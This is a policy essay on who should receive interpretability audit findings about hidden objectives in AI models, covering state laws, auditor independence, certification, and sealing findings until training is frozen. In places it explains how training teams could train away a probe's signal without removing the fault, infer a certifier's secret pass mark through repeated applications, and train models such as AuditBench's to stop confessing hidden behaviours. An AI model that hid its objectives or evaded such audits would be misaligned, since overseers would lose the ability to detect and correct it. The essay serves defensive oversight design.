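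A regulator that holds model weights or the details of a probe becomes a target for thieves. California's emergency office must limit access to reports on internal model use to staff who need to know, and the AI Office can specify a secure channel for Model Reports. It would be safer still for government auditors to work on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions.

Companies also worry that whatever they tell a regulator will end up in court. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law, and New York has similar exemptions. However, New York's exemption for the summaries refers to section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422, and a litigant might try to exploit the mismatch. An exemption also doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. AI laws could partly address this by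 adopting a rule from federal banking law, under which a bank that gives a regulator a legally privileged document keeps the right to withhold it from others.

Political pressure is harder to guard against. California's law gives way where it conflicts with federal law or with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so federal officials could weaken it without the state's agreement. California will publish annual reports with anonymised information about incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028, but these reports will not show whether an official ignored a finding to please a governor. Legislators could require the regulator to record its reasons whenever it takes no action on a serious finding, and could let an independent inspector read them.

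### The incentive not to look

A duty to report findings also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that never runs a probe will discover less. Neither state requires interpretability audits, and a company that has not looked can say in good faith that it knows of no hidden objectives.

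The EU's Code deals with this better. It requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators should get access to the model's activations where appropriate, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. As interpretability methods improve, a company will find it harder to justify leaving them out. The company still chooses the methods, though, and could pick ones that rarely find anything.

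The most direct remedy is to require audits at fixed checkpoints and make companies report every audit they run, including those that find nothing. A regulator would then notice if a company had stopped looking. It could also audit a few randomly chosen models itself and compare the results with the companies' own.

Legal protections can also make reporting less risky. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and legislators could give the same assurance for audit findings, with much heavier penalties for concealing one. California protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's Attorney General about a serious danger. Large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Interpretability researchers employed by developers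 would probably qualify for this protection, but outside auditors would not. New York's act has no equivalent. The Code's chairs have asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel.

These protections help only after somebody has found something. If every odd probe reading led to a government report, researchers might stop doing the exploratory work that makes probes better. A reporting duty could therefore apply to models a company intends to use or release, and exempt small models it trains only for research.

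## What happens when an external certifier receives the findings?

An external certifier can tell a company whether its model passed and keep the evidence to itself. Withholding the evidence is harder for a board committee, which has to make sure someone fixes the fault, and for a regulator, which may have to show its evidence in court. But a certifier's only power over the company is to refuse the certificate, and it usually depends on the company for access and its fee. Under current proposals and laws, the company also receives much more than a pass-or-fail result.

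### Auditing and certifying

An outside auditor gets access to a model or to a company's records, runs probes or other tests, and records its findings. A certifier compares those findings with a standard and issues or refuses a certificate. If separate organisations do the two jobs, the auditor can send its evidence to the certifier, and the company need only learn the result. If one firm does both, the company that pays for the audit will usually expect to read the findings.

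Some firms already sell reviews of a company's controls together with tests of its AI agents. According to Desai, the professional body for American accountants now offers a joint service with AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for agents. Accountants examine the company's general controls, and testers check its agents against AIUC's standard and retest them every quarter.

Nobody has a comparable standard for hidden objectives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the most advanced AI systems in general lack universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. A certifier judging a model's unspoken awareness of being tested would have to decide what share of flagged responses is too high. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the share flagged depended on an arbitrary choice of how many tokens to sample.

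### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors, with access to confidential information, check whether AI companies' safety claims are true and whether their practices are good enough. Several of its many co-authors work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can miss a riskier model that only employees use.

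It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to important systems, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
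| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus inspection of hardware by several teams | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 involves only limited use of interpretability. Auditors may examine a model's internals to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming, but comprehensive interpretability research starts at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if heavy investment began soon. A company could therefore follow their near-term advice even if no outsider had searched its models for hidden objectives.

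### Tests the company cannot watch

The paper's best protection against adjustment is a secure test environment, where the company can neither observe nor influence the auditor's tests and so can't train the model to pass them. Regulators test food, medical devices and car emissions in a similar way. The company would also promise not to view, keep or train on the test inputs and outputs without permission. Auditors could plant recognisable data in the tests to help detect later whether the company broke this promise.

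In an interpretability audit, the company wants to protect its weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to protect its probe from the company. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, could in principle hold both and release only the result. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out software for such evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in production.

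The secrecy mostly ends when the auditor writes its report. Under the proposal, the board and the relevant executives receive the whole report, including the auditor's reasoning and recommendations. Some regulators may receive it too. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

Under the proposal, the auditor may leave out documentation that would compromise the test, and it does not have to make its unique techniques reproducible. It could use these exceptions to keep a probe's layer and direction out of the report. The training team could still learn what the probe found, either from the redacted report or from an executive in charge of training. Accounting rules have the same weakness, since they protect the details of the auditor's method but give managers the finding.

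### Correcting a draft

Under the paper's fairness provisions, the company would learn of the findings even sooner. It could correct factual errors in the draft, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions before the auditor finalizes them. Brundage and colleagues want tight control over these exchanges so that the company doesn't push the auditor into a more favorable conclusion. They worry about suppression, but seeing a draft also makes it easier for the company to make adjustments.

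Suppose an auditor sends a company a draft in May reporting that a probe found signs of concealment when the model writes code for graders. The company has four weeks to reply, and the auditor plans to test the release version in June. Even if the company accepts every word, the right to reply gives its training team four weeks to work on the behaviour described in the draft.

The right is still worth keeping, because auditors do make mistakes. They may test the wrong checkpoint, or misread a line of code that a company engineer could explain in a minute. The auditor could ask about such facts without showing the draft. For disputes about the evidence itself, the paper mentions an arrangement from company mergers that might help, a "clean team" that reads a rival's confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could appoint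 a clean team of interpretability researchers to check the draft and bar them from working on that model. They would need to be skilled enough to spot an error, and the company may not have many such people to spare.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues would tie each certificate to stated conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. This makes good sense for interpretability audits, since a little further training can create or hide a fault. But nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

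A strict rule about which updates require a new certificate would make a company that updates its model every few weeks reapply repeatedly, and each new audit would give a faulty model another chance to pass. Under a loose rule, a model could keep its old certificate after it no longer resembled the one the auditor saw. One compromise is to treat a new audit after a small update as another attempt on the same model, with the earlier results attached. The certifier could then distinguish a model that had passed every time from one that passed only after three refusals.

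### What state laws require

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of leading AI developers. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The size thresholds match California's.

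The auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that endangers security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep a full copy until five years after the model goes out of use.

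This audit checks whether the developer has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as the law requires. It doesn't assess the model, but it could still be useful for interpretability. If a company promised in its framework never to train on the results of an interpretability audit, an outside auditor would have to check that promise every year, with access to unredacted records. The check would be worth having because a technical error broke a similar barrier around the models' written reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the law doesn't require the promise, and a company might leave it out because an auditor would check it.

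California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026 but did not require anyone to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that, under the first law, the state will open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must give the company the results, documentation showing their basis and, where appropriate, measures to correct each deficiency.

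If the law applied to interpretability audits, the auditor could not give the company only a verdict. But the law probably doesn't cover a probe for hidden objectives, because the probe examines a model and not the company's controls. The law also doesn't specify who at the company must receive the report, so the auditor could deliver it to a board committee and let the committee decide what the training team sees.

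The other law creates a class of expert auditors called independent verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored it, describes the framework as voluntary and effective from 1 January. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing these organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each will send the state a yearly report on its methods and changes in its funding, but the report need not include its findings on any model. The law does not specify who receives an individual assessment or who may publish it, which leaves both to the contract.

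An earlier draft of SB 813 came much closer to real certification than the final law does. Approved bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence, so developers have less reason to seek an assessment, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

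### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and much the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with narrower assignments for METR and three other organisations.

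Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

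METR doesn't issue certificates, so its influence comes from what it can publish. The publication terms protect it well against suppression. But Anthropic has to read a report before deciding what to redact, so it will learn of a finding before the public does. Anthropic's employees may also talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, and in those conversations an evaluator might mention an odd probe result to someone who is about to retrain the model.

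Using company hardware is another difficulty, because an employer can usually see what happens on its own laptops and servers. Anthropic may not want to look, but this is not the sealed test environment that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The company also withholds details of its models' architecture, some of which an evaluator would probably need to build its own interpretability tools, such as a natural language autoencoder.

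On 5 November, METR published the first report to appear after this announcement, a study which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He attributed the redactions to commercial sensitivity and the danger of showing competitors how to go faster. The study began before the embedded team arrived and is separate from its work, so it isn't a test of the new terms.

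Anthropic's proposals for the rest of the industry are more modest. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that each leading developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports. That evaluator would mostly judge findings the developer already had.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let a company choose and pay its auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, and California will apply the same rule to its verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access to the next model if its report is harsh. They wanted the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

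The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Each year, plants there had to choose and pay an outside firm to audit their pollution, and the results went to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in a randomised trial published in 2013.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

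Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

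This evidence is unusually strong because chance decided which plants got the new system. The trial changed several things together, so it is hard to tell how much the random assignment of auditors, the central fund and the repeat measurements each contributed. But it suggests that a ban on paying for good results would be a weak safeguard by itself. Even without a contract that rewarded a clean report, a plant in Gujarat could put pressure on its auditor, because it could hire a different one the next year.

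An AI version could work much the same way. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors and check some of their work. Checking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the smoke again, because a second interpretability audit might make the same mistake as the first. The independent body could instead give auditors some models with faults planted by researchers, without telling them which ones, and see who found them. Passing this test would at least show that an auditor could find a fault and was willing to report it, though natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

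Honest auditing would also affect AI companies somewhat differently. A factory had to put out less smoke to get a better reading from an honest auditor, but an AI company could retrain its model until the probe stopped detecting the problem, even if the problem remained. AI companies would therefore still need separate rules about who learns of a finding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer can put pressure on those who certify its products through more than money. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, these employees judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the safety rules, while Boeing managers set their pay and controlled their careers.

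The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A committee of the House of Representatives investigated and, in its September 2020 report, described a Boeing survey from 2016, when the certification work was at its height. Of the respondents doing the FAA's work, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

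These employees acted for the FAA but reported to managers within Boeing, and the finding apparently never left the company. They may have kept quiet because of pressure, or because they thought the problem was solved or unimportant. But in a survey, more than a quarter of respondents feared the consequences of speaking up, which is a bad sign for any certifier that relies on such employees.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer selects for this work. The company faces fines if its managers interfere with them, and the employees can talk directly to advisers at the FAA. They still work for the manufacturer. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs.

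METR's team at Anthropic is in a better position because its members work for METR, so Anthropic can't cut their pay if it dislikes a report. But Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the evaluators may hope to work at an AI company one day. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with the company while they take part in the audit. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months afterwards, which would have protected much better against auditors trying to impress the company.

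### Too few qualified people

Very few people can carry out an interpretability audit, and many of them have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit but let other specialists help if they disclose their shares. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few leading AI companies that an audit firm specialising in them could hardly stay below that threshold.

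Staff shortages also limit what the embedded team can do. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, but that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, so he may be inclined to want more of them, but the numbers support his argument, since a team of six that reads everything has little time for experiments on the weights.

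METR also works with OpenAI, and such overlap will often occur in a small profession. If METR used the same probe at both companies, one training team's knowledge of a finding could spoil the test at the other, especially when researchers change jobs. A certifier would need more than one method and would have to retire a probe once too many people knew how it worked.

Auditors also face legal risks out of proportion to their fees. A company could sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price, and a small auditor might turn down the riskiest models for that reason. The paper suggests giving limited legal protection to auditors who follow good practice.

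Protecting the model weights also makes it harder to separate the auditor from the certifier. Illinois allows developers to make auditors work on the company's premises and to limit the notes and copies they make. This lowers the risk of theft, but if the evidence can't leave the premises, an external certifier has to send its own people in or trust the auditor's account.

### Shopping and the pass mark

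A company that expects one certifier to refuse its model can go to another. Brundage and colleagues hope standard contracts will make this less rewarding by giving every auditor similar access and the same freedom to report. They point to AEF-1, a first standard for evaluators of advanced AI. It calls for disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, what access it had, any limits on publication and any financial dependence on the company. Payment may not depend on the result, and evaluators choose their own methods. As they describe it, the standard covers the evaluator's independence but doesn't address who at the company may read a finding.

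They also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent results. To expose companies that shop around for a certifier, the tracker would have to include abandoned applications. Otherwise a model that passed with a third certifier after two had refused it would look as good as one that passed on the first attempt.

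High fees won't discourage repeated applications either. At about $1 million each, ten audits would cost $10 million, a small sum for a company selling a frontier model. A certifier that charges for each application also profits from refusing a company if that company reapplies.

Repeated applications can also give away the pass mark. As an illustration, suppose that a certifier refuses any model that shows hidden test awareness in more than a certain share of its responses, and keeps that share secret. A company can vary the share in its own models and estimate it with a probe of its own. It submits a version at 50%. If that fails it tries 25%, and if it passes it tries 75%, halving the uncertainty each time. After $k$ applications the company knows the pass mark to within

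$$\frac{100}{2^{k}} \text{ percentage points}$$

which is less than one point after seven applications, although the certifier has never said anything but "pass" or "fail". In practice noise would slow this down, because the two probes would not agree exactly and neither would give the same reading every time. Few companies would do it deliberately. But a team that keeps adjusting a model and resubmitting it will gradually learn the same thing, and may end up with a model just inside the limit, like the smoke readings in Gujarat.

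The certifier could vary the test between applications, impose a waiting period after a refusal, or limit how many times a company may apply with versions of the same model. Varying the test is the weakest option if the new test looks for the same signs. A limit on applications works only if other certifiers honour it, so certifiers would need to share their refusals with each other. Companies would object that this amounts to a blacklist. The shared record would be fairer if each entry listed what had changed in the model since the last refusal.

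## How does holding disclosure until training is frozen work?

A board committee, a regulator or a certifier would find it hard to keep a finding from the training team permanently, but easier to withhold it for a few months. Auditors examine the model while it trains, and someone outside the training team, who could be any of these three recipients, holds the results until the team can no longer use them to change the model it wants to release. How much protection the delay gives depends on what the company freezes.

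### What a company can freeze

Freezing the weights stops a finding from changing the model before the release decision, but the team can still switch to another checkpoint. The company has saved many during training, all with fixed weights, so if the team hears that the final one failed, it can put forward last week's instead.

If the team may submit five checkpoints in turn until one passes, each checkpoint is another attempt at passing the audit, just as a useless repair is. If their results were independent, the chance that the released model is aligned would again fall from 50% to 21%. Checkpoints from one run would tend to pass or fail together, so the actual drop would be smaller. The company can avoid the drop entirely by freezing its choice of release candidate, naming a single checkpoint before anyone opens the findings.

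The company can also freeze the recipe, meaning the data, the rewards, the settings and the point at which training will stop. The weights keep changing during the run, but people can no longer steer them in response to a finding. The freeze doesn't remove an audit score that is already part of the reward, so someone has to check for that first. A recipe freeze is also hard to maintain, because large runs break down and engineers have to step in. Someone who hasn't seen the findings should approve the engineers' changes.

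In research published in August 2026, Anthropic used something close to a recipe freeze. AI research agents proposed methods for correcting ten alignment failures, and the researchers compared the methods on one set of benchmarks. They then tested the best method on a benchmark they had not used to choose it, and in open-ended audits with an automated tool called Petri. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, even in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for repairs in general, but behavioural tests could miss a fault that a method had only hidden.

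### From the first checkpoint to the release decision

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, with audits on days 25, 50, 75 and 100. Before the run starts, the auditors and the holder of the findings write down which tests they will run, what counts as a failure and what will happen if there is one. The training team knows the audit dates but not the tests.

The team hands over a copy of the weights on each scheduled date, whatever else is happening. The fixed schedule keeps the auditors from accidentally revealing that they have a finding. If they asked for an extra copy on day 52, the team would guess that they had found something on day 50.

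The auditors then seal the finding. They send the report to its holder and publish a short code computed from it:

$$c = H(s \,\Vert\, f)$$

Here $f$ is the report, $s$ is a long random string placed in front of it, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a code that nobody can practically reverse or match with a different text. When the auditors later reveal $s$ and $f$, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has rewritten the report. Without the random string, an engineer could compute the codes for "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched the public code. Publishing the code also makes it harder to suppress the report, because people can see that a code was published with no report to match it.

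Training stops on day 100. The company names its candidate, and the auditors examine exactly those weights. The holder then opens all four findings together. The training team can see them then too, since it can no longer change the candidate and may notice a mistake, such as a mislabelled checkpoint.

The earlier findings help the auditors interpret the last one. If a sign of concealment was strong on day 50 and absent on day 100, the team can't have trained it away in response to the audit, because nobody on the team knew about it. Ordinary training could still have taught the model to hide it, so the auditors should look again with another method. If the sign first appeared on day 75, the search for a cause can start with whatever changed after day 50.

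The company can now release the model, restrict it or discard it. A restriction might limit the model to a few customers or deny it access to the internet. Restricting the model doesn't change its weights, so the audit findings still apply to the version people use. Discarding the model wastes the training run, so the company will be strongly tempted to train it a little more instead.

### After a failed audit

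If the team resumes training the model, it does so knowing what the auditors found. In the arithmetic based on MacDermott's example, a model that passed on the second attempt after a useless repair had only a 10% chance of being aligned. Freezing the weights again before the second audit doesn't help, because it keeps the team from using the second finding but the team has already used the first.

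The same knowledge can weaken the audit of the next model, even if the company trains that model from scratch and submits it only once. Let $q$ be the share of misaligned models that pass. With MacDermott's other numbers, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9\,q} = \frac{1}{1 + 10q}$$

If the team knows nothing about the test, $q$ is 10% and the chance is 50%. If what the team learned from the last audit raises $q$ to 50%, the chance falls to 17%, and if it raises $q$ to 90%, the test is useless. These values of $q$ are illustrative, and the real effect may be much smaller.

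A freeze therefore protects one verdict, and to protect the next, the company needs a test that the team hasn't learned about. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* adds that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. With his main numbers, a model that passes two independent tests has a 90% chance of being aligned. If disclosure has ruined one test, passing the other still gives a 50% chance. In his pessimistic case, where only 1% of models are aligned and passing each test merely doubles the odds, a model would have to pass seven independent tests to be more likely aligned than not.

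Nobody has seven independent tests for hidden objectives. Two probes built from the same examples would probably miss the same faults, so they would count as little more than one test. Each full disclosure uses up some of the few independent tests a company has, so the company should know how many remain before it discloses a finding in full.

### How a data monitoring committee works

Clinical trials have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. The sponsor of a trial, often a drug company, compares patients on a treatment with patients on a placebo or another treatment. If the people running the trial learned halfway through which group was doing better, they might change whom they enrolled or how they analysed the results, without meaning to cheat. But somebody has to monitor the results in case the treatment is killing people. In 1967 an outside advisory group advised the US National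 Institutes of Health to give this job to a formal committee.

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, thinks these committees should work. It is still a draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, and will eventually replace guidance from 2006. The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

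The sponsor usually helps appoint the members. Apart from being paid to serve, they should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor and no other role in the trial. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The FDA admits that requiring very strict independence would exclude the researchers who know most, and interpretability has the same problem.

An independent statistician compares the groups' results and writes a report in two parts. The open part covers matters such as enrolment and dropouts, and the sponsor may read it. The closed part contains the comparison, which the committee discusses with only the statistician present. The FDA treats the comparison as secret even when the report labels the groups only "A" and "B". AI companies should be as careful with coded results. A training team that received a score for "probe 7" could train until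 the score fell, without learning what probe 7 measured.

After each review, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue the trial, change it, suspend it until someone has resolved a doubt, or stop it. A change might be a lower dose or a warning to patients. The sponsor makes the final decision. Most often the committee recommends continuing as planned, and its report can be a single sentence. When it recommends a change, it should pass on only the data the sponsor needs to decide. At a public FDA meeting in 2001, a speaker gave the example of a sponsor that wants to know whether its trial has a 60% chance of success. The sponsor needs to hear only whether the chance is above or below 60%.

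The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results. The sponsor, who hasn't seen them, can still respond to outside news without anyone suspecting that the results influenced its decision. A sealed audit would give a training team the same freedom. The team could replace a bad dataset in the middle of a run, and nobody could accuse it of trying to pass a probe.

Even "continue" lets the team infer that no finding so far has been bad enough to stop the run. The auditors can limit this leak by setting the threshold for stopping a run well away from the pass mark for release.

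### The LIGHT trial

Naltrexone-bupropion, sold as Contrave, is a weight-loss drug that slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in early trials. The FDA would not approve it until a larger trial had examined its effect on the heart. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues (2016) report on this trial, known as LIGHT, in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*. They randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the drug or a placebo and counted those who had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The trial was to run until 378 such events had occurred.

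Before the drug could go on sale, the FDA required the results after about a quarter of the events to rule out a doubling of the risk. The final results had to rule out an increase of 40%. Somebody at the sponsor, Orexigen, had to see the early result to apply for approval, so the design let a small team see it. Nobody involved in running the trial was allowed to learn it until the end.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
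|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

The hazard ratio compares the rate of events in the two groups, and a figure below 1 favours the drug. In November 2013, the monitoring committee gave Orexigen the 25% result, which suggested that the drug, suspected of harming the heart, protected it.

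Orexigen told more than 100 people inside and outside the company the result, according to NEJM (2015), a blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, it announced that far too many people knew the result and that LIGHT could no longer be used for the second hurdle. It still encouraged the company to finish the trial.

In March 2015 a patent publication disclosed the early result and claimed that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk. Orexigen's shares closed up 32% on 3 March, according to Scrip's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*. On the same day, the trial's statisticians completed the analysis at 50% of planned events, and most of the apparent benefit had gone. Between the two analyses, 55 patients on the drug had an event, compared with 43 on placebo.

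In May 2015, the trial's academic leaders recommended stopping it, and the companies agreed. Steven Nissen, who chaired the leaders' committee, told TCTMD in *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* that they had not wanted to stop but had no choice after the release. The leaders published the 50% figures to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart.

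Both later confidence intervals end below 1.4, but the drug had not met the second requirement because the trial's plan allowed that judgement only at the end. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain and that a new trial would take at least three to four years. In March 2026, DecenTrialz's *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination* still listed a later randomised trial as recruiting patients.

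The trial lost its credibility because of the leak, and nearly 9,000 people had taken part in a study that could not answer its main question. Nissen and colleagues don't claim that the leak changed what happened to any patient. An AI company that looked at a sealed audit early would have the same trouble persuading outsiders that the final pass meant anything, even if nobody had acted on what they saw.

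Orexigen also had good news to disclose, and its share price shows how valuable such news can be. An AI company halfway through a promising training run might likewise want to show investors a clean audit. In a commentary quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warn that repeated breaches of confidentiality could force the FDA to require complete safety trials before approval. Companies would then lose the early decision that secrecy had made possible.

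### Where the comparison fails

A model in training changes every day, and the team can change it in response to an audit finding. In a drug trial, a leaked result may influence doctors, patients and the sponsor, but it does not change the drug's chemistry.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors. The researchers trained a behaviour into each model and found that the models often confessed to it when asked. To make the exercise more realistic, they trained the models to resist revealing it, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and KTO, in which it learns from answers marked as good or bad. They wanted to keep the behaviour but remove its most obvious sign. A team that learned of a confession and simply trained the model to stop making it could accidentally produce the same result.

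Secrecy therefore matters more in a training run than in a drug trial, but early findings are less useful. The first 94 events in the LIGHT trial still counted towards its final total, whereas a finding from day 25 of a training run describes weights that training has since replaced.

Trials also fix their stopping criteria beforehand. The FDA wants a written charter in place before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Early criteria for declaring success need to be strict, because every extra look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a benefit. LIGHT's committee could recommend stopping for clear benefit or harm at 50% and 75% of planned events. At 50% it used a 99.7% confidence interval, so a drug with no effect had about a 0.3% chance of appearing to have one.

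AI companies have no agreed criteria of this kind, and an audit measures only signs of a fault, whereas doctors can confirm a heart attack. A company can still write its own rule before training starts. The number in that rule may be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody can adjust it after seeing the result.

### Dangerous models before the freeze

A model can do harm long before its weights are final, because companies use unfinished models internally, as Anthropic did with early versions of Mythos Preview. If an auditor found on day 25 that a model was likely to steal passwords, sealing that finding until day 100 would protect the audit, but the staff it was meant to serve would keep using the model without knowing the risk.

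Waiting also means that a repair discards more training. Suppose faulty data enters the run on day 20 and an audit detects its effect on day 25. If the team hears immediately, it can return to a checkpoint from day 20 and lose five days of training. If it hears only when training is frozen on day 100, the same repair loses 80 days, and the team may well persuade itself that the fault is tolerable.

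The company can deal with much of the danger by treating internal use as a separate release. It freezes a copy of the model for its staff, auditors examine that copy, and someone outside the training team decides whether staff may use it. Training continues on another copy. LIGHT was meant to work in a similar way, with a small team using the early result for one decision while the others running the trial continued without knowing it. For short trials, the FDA suggests pausing before each dose increase so that a committee has time to review the data. An AI company could likewise pause before it gives a model a new permission, such as running code on its servers.

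The problem of late repairs is harder to reduce. A company can share findings freely during small trial runs and seal only those from the large run, which would catch some faults cheaply. It would still learn late about any fault that appears only at full scale. For minor faults with an obvious cause, withholding the findings may not be worth the delay in repairs.

### An emergency exception

Some findings can't wait for the next scheduled decision, so the company should write an exception into the rules before the training run begins.

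Any auditor should be able to raise the alarm, but a safety officer chosen by the holder of the findings should decide whether to act on it. This officer would be like the person outside the training team whom a board committee could authorise to stop a run. The officer could also suspend internal use, and the holder would then have perhaps two days to confirm or lift the order. The research lead and the chief executive should not be able to invoke the exception, because both have reasons to want to see the results early.

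The evidence need not be as strong as for a final verdict. The FDA usually accepts less proof of harm to stop a trial than it would require to establish a benefit, because wrongly stopping a trial is normally easier to correct than wrongly continuing it. In its guidance, the FDA also notes that some rare reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin disease, can implicate a drug after a single case. Heart attacks in older patients also happen without the drug, so the committee has to compare rates between the groups.

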